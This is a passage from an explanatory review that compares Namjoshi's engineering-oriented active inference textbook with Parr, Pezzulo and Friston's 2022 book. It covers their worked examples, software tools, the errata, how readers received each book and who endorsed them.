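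This planning can take a lot of computing power. In DoorKey, the planner of Nuijten and colleagues ran 3,000 optimisation steps for each move, or up to 105,000 in an episode. It needed no training, though, because the researchers supplied the model. *JAXbounce* (2026), which introduces a Pong-like benchmark for active inference, reports that its more than 10,000 agent simulations also took a lot of computing power. The researchers hope to reduce this by sampling plans more efficiently and by *amortising* inference, which usually means training a neural network in advance to do the inference. A fair test of Namjoshi's bet would count all the computing power, including training, that each method needs to reach the same performance.

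*Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent* (2025) gives some support to his claim about data. A simulated robot had to reach a target while learning how its own controls worked, in a single trial of 1,000 seconds. The researchers compared two versions of the same agent, one minimising free energy and the other a standard control cost. Averaged over ten experiments, the free-energy version ended closer to the target, because by then it had learned a much better model of the robot. It began with very small movements and made larger ones as it became more certain. But the comparison was with a conventional controller, so it provides little evidence about deep learning.

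De Vries, who favours active inference, wrote in March 2026 that the engineering case for it "remains largely unvalidated". In small experiments, researchers have demonstrated most of the advantages he describes, but they have not done so in large physical systems that have to respond in real time.

For discrete models, engineers can start with pymdp, now at version 1.0. Van Oostrum and colleagues provide a smaller Python implementation that works with pymdp's environments and is easier to read. In the experiments by Nuijten and colleagues, pymdp's planners could not run DoorKey because they had to list every possible state and observation. RxInfer, a Julia package, instead splits inference into many small local calculations. De Vries calls it the most mature open-source tool of its kind, but says it still lacks the robustness, documentation and community support that engineers expect from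 production software.

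## Comparison with the 2022 textbook, and the book's reception

Engineers can also learn these methods from Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2022), which MIT Press published four years before Namjoshi's book. It has 312 pages and is free to download. Friston writes in the preface that it is for people who want to model sentient behaviour for science "or, possibly, artificial intelligence", whereas Namjoshi's main purpose is software.

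Friston also admits in the preface that he wrote little of the book, because it needed a "crisp and clear writing style that is beyond me". He credits Thomas Parr, a neuroscientist at Oxford, and Giovanni Pezzulo of Italy's National Research Council.

### Two roads into the theory

Parr and colleagues introduce active inference by two routes. The first, which they call the "low road", starts from the idea that the brain works out the causes of its sensations by Bayesian inference. In their opening example, a person thinks there is a 90% chance that she is looking at an apple and a 10% chance that it is a frog. Apples jump with probability 0.01 and frogs with probability 0.81, so the total probability of a jump is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. When the object jumps, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a frog from 0.1 to 0.081 / 0.09 = 0.9.

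This is the factory-alarm calculation with different numbers, but Parr and colleagues also use it to separate two quantities that newcomers easily confuse. Surprise is −ln 0.09 = 2.4, and it measures how badly the model predicted the jump. *Bayesian surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her beliefs before and after the jump, and it measures how far she changed her mind:

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76

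If she had been certain of an apple, surprise would have been much higher, at −ln 0.01 = 4.6, but Bayesian surprise would have been zero, because no evidence can change a belief held with certainty. When planning, an active inference agent tries to keep surprise low but seeks Bayesian surprise, because the information gain in expected free energy is the average Bayesian surprise that a plan should produce.

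The "high road" starts from the need to survive, which for a fish includes staying in water, and leads to the free energy principle. This chapter also explains Markov blankets, which Namjoshi saved for his second volume. Part of the reason to expect a living thing to minimise free energy therefore appears only in the older book.

The two roads meet in chapter 4, which covers the mathematics of both discrete and continuous models. Chapter 5 then proposes how neurons might do these calculations. For example, it links dopamine to the precision of policies, which is how strongly an agent favours the plans with the best scores. In the planning method described earlier, that precision is the constant that multiplies G before the softmax.

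The second half of the book is practical. It begins with a recipe for designing a model, then covers discrete models in a 28-page chapter and continuous models in a 20-page one. On Machine Learning Street Talk, Namjoshi praised this separation for making the differences between the two clearer. The chapter on continuous models ends with hybrid models, in which an agent chooses one of a few targets and then moves its eyes smoothly to it.

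In one of the continuous examples, two songbirds share a model of the same song. Each bird predicts that it will hear the song, and this prediction comes true while the other bird sings. When the other stops, the silence produces a prediction error, which the listener removes by singing. The birds end up taking turns, although neither has a rule for doing so.

Chapter 9 is for experimenters, and an engineer building a robot can skip it. It shows how to fit a model to the choices people make in a behavioural task, so that a researcher can compare individuals or groups.

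### What readers have made of the 2022 book

Lars-Gunnar Lundh, a psychologist at Lund University, gives the book a mostly sympathetic reading in *Book review* (2026). He wanted to know whether active inference could help to unify psychology, and he thinks it might.

Lundh's main difficulty is with preferences. In most theories, an organism values food or safety. Parr and colleagues say instead that it believes it will probably find them, which they call an "implicit optimism bias". Lundh doubts that bacteria can have beliefs about what is likely, since such beliefs seem to require a more complex creature.

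The objection matters little for the engineering, because a "belief" in a monitoring program is a probability in a table, and nobody has to suppose that the program holds an opinion. The objection to the biology is stronger. A defender can reply that the bacterium only behaves as if it had beliefs, but a biologist still has to find out what inside the bacterium produces that behaviour.

Lundh also finds little in the book about how a creature comes to sort the world into categories. The same gap affects engineers when they have to set the boundary between "normal" and "hot" themselves.

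Lundh defends the theory against the well-known objection that if organisms only wanted to reduce surprise, they would go into a dark room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated this objection in 2024 against a closely related theory. Lundh answers that surprise is always relative to a model. Humans have evolved to expect light and to explore, so a person who enters a dark room turns on the lamp. Some cave animals have different models and do stay in the dark.

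This answers the objection. But if the theory can account for both the person who leaves and the animal that stays by assigning them different models, then the explanation depends mostly on those models. Lundh himself concludes that the theory needs a much more detailed account of them.

A version of the dark room problem can arise in a factory if the monitoring program can switch off its vibration sensor. The program would then receive a perfectly predictable series of blanks. Expected free energy discourages this because the program would learn nothing from the blanks, and also because "no reading" can be listed as an outcome to avoid, if the engineer thinks of it.

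General readers like the book but find it hard. In January 2026, 84% of its 111 Goodreads ratings were four or five stars. Craig Martin, who gave it four stars, estimated that he understood about a quarter of it, and warned hobbyists that the code seemed meant more for Matlab, a commercial programming environment, than for Python. Romann Weber called it essentially a textbook, useful to someone with a particular model to build but hard for readers who are merely curious.

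Two readers made complaints that are more interesting than those about difficulty. Daniel objected, much as Lundh did, that the book treats an intention as a prior belief and explains why this is useful but not why it is true. Eric wrote that expected free energy is the book's one new idea and that it is introduced "unmotivated". Champion and colleagues had already used algebra to make a similar complaint in 2024.

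MIT Press's *Active Inference Book Post-Publication Corrections* is also useful to engineers who copy equations from the 2022 book. Most of its 18 entries are small, but a few correct errors that would break a program. One box has the reader maximise expected free energy instead of minimising it, which would produce an agent that prefers its worst plan. An equation in the continuous chapter lacks a minus sign, so the estimate would move up the slope instead of down. A figure in the Matlab appendix swaps the left and right cues.

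### How the two books compare

| | Parr and colleagues | Namjoshi |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Researchers who model brains and behaviour | Engineers, and others from outside neuroscience |
| Length | 312 pages | 644 pages |
| Price and access | Free download; $42 hardback, $38 paperback | $195 hardback |
| Mathematical background | A short refresher in the text and an 18-page appendix | Introduces the machine learning and statistics in the main text, with further appendices |
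| Neuroscience | One chapter on neurons and one on behavioural data | Some background, with less emphasis |
| Simulations | Example models in two chapters and annotated Matlab code | Worked examples, simulations and detailed walkthroughs |

The books also order their material differently. The 2022 book's recipe for building a model starts on page 105, after it has covered the two roads to active inference, the mathematics and the neurobiology. Namjoshi told Machine Learning Street Talk that he wanted readers to understand the modelling process first, "rather than just jumping into all these terms and theories". Engineers who learn by building things will probably prefer his order.

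Parr and colleagues compress the background mathematics into an 18-page appendix that covers linear algebra, Taylor series, variational calculus and more. This is enough to remind someone who once knew the material, but probably not enough to teach it. Namjoshi's book is twice as long and has less neuroscience, so he has room to go more slowly.

The 2022 book is the obvious choice for a psychologist or neuroscientist, and it is the only one of the two whose contents list confirms a chapter on neurons or behavioural data. Namjoshi's book suits an engineer who has decided to build active inference agents and wants both families of model explained at length. Someone who hasn't decided can first read chapters 2, 4, 6 and 7 of the 2022 book, which are free, cover inference, planning and model design, and total just under a hundred pages. Parr and colleagues published the book under a Creative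 Commons licence, so a teacher can hand out whole copies but can't sell them or circulate an altered version.

The 2022 book by Parr and colleagues derives discrete and continuous models from the same principle and then combines them, and MIT Press described it as "the first comprehensive treatment of active inference". This makes it hard to accept the publisher's claim, in its description of Namjoshi's book, that decades of research had produced "a vast literature but no unifying treatment".

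The claim was fairer when Namjoshi began reading in 2018. Newcomers then had tutorials, such as the one by Buckley and colleagues on continuous models, but no textbook on the whole subject. Van Oostrum and colleagues have since written a short guide to the discrete models, which came out in a journal in May 2025, after Namjoshi had delivered his manuscript. The field still lacked a long textbook that put engineering first.

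### The reception of Namjoshi's book

Namjoshi's book has been out for less than nine months and appears to have no independent reviews, reader ratings or published list of errors. Its Goodreads discussion page was empty a month after publication. This is weak evidence about the book's quality, because Lundh's review of the 2022 textbook appeared four years after that book was published, and a $195 hardback will attract fewer casual readers than a free download.

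So far the praise comes from people connected to Namjoshi or to the theory. The most prominent is Friston, whose endorsement appears on the bookseller's page. He calls the textbook "a remarkable book" and an "encyclopedic resource" that gives a "deeply informed and pragmatic account" of artificial and natural intelligence.

Friston founded the theory and co-wrote the other textbook, so he is well placed to notice if Namjoshi has misunderstood something. He also wants the theory to spread, and Pezzulo, Parr and Friston's *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (2024) lists him at the research lab of VERSES, Namjoshi's former employer. His endorsement is good evidence that the book represents the field as he sees it, but weak evidence that a beginner can follow it, especially since he says he can't write clearly himself.

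The Active Inference Institute has known the text the longest. Its *January 2023 Newsletter* (2023) announced a group to work through Namjoshi's draft, which the group finished about 18 months later. At its *Quarterly Roundtable #2 in 2024* (2024), the Institute predicted that the book would bring a "transformative improvement to the landscape of learning and applying Active Inference".

The group's stated aim was to help Namjoshi make the book as good as possible, and he ran it with Daniel Friedman, one of the Institute's officers. Their 18 months of weekly questions probably improved the text by exposing many unclear passages before printing. But people who have helped to improve a book for that long are likely to be fond of it, and unlike buyers, they could ask its author whenever they got stuck.

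Ron Green, who interviewed Namjoshi for the podcast Hidden Layers, said he was lucky to have had an early look at the first volume. He was being courteous to a guest rather than assessing the book, and the podcast belongs to KUNGFU.AI, where Namjoshi used to work.

The Institute started a new group on the published book on 21 April 2026, five weeks after it came out. According to the *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026), the members were still meeting every week. The 2022 book had a similar start, with its first group in May 2022 and its seventh beginning in July 2024. If Namjoshi's book also attracts repeated groups, that will show steady demand among people who already want to learn active inference, but not how many of them gave up or whether those who finished could build a working agent. A teacher could find out by setting the same modelling task to one class that used Namjoshi and another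 that used Parr and colleagues.

It is unclear whether any university course has adopted the book. Texas A&M's library has shelved a copy with its new books, and its catalogue listed it as on loan. Anyone considering buying the book for $195 can learn more from the online recordings of the Institute's weekly meetings, which should show where readers who did not help with the draft get stuck.
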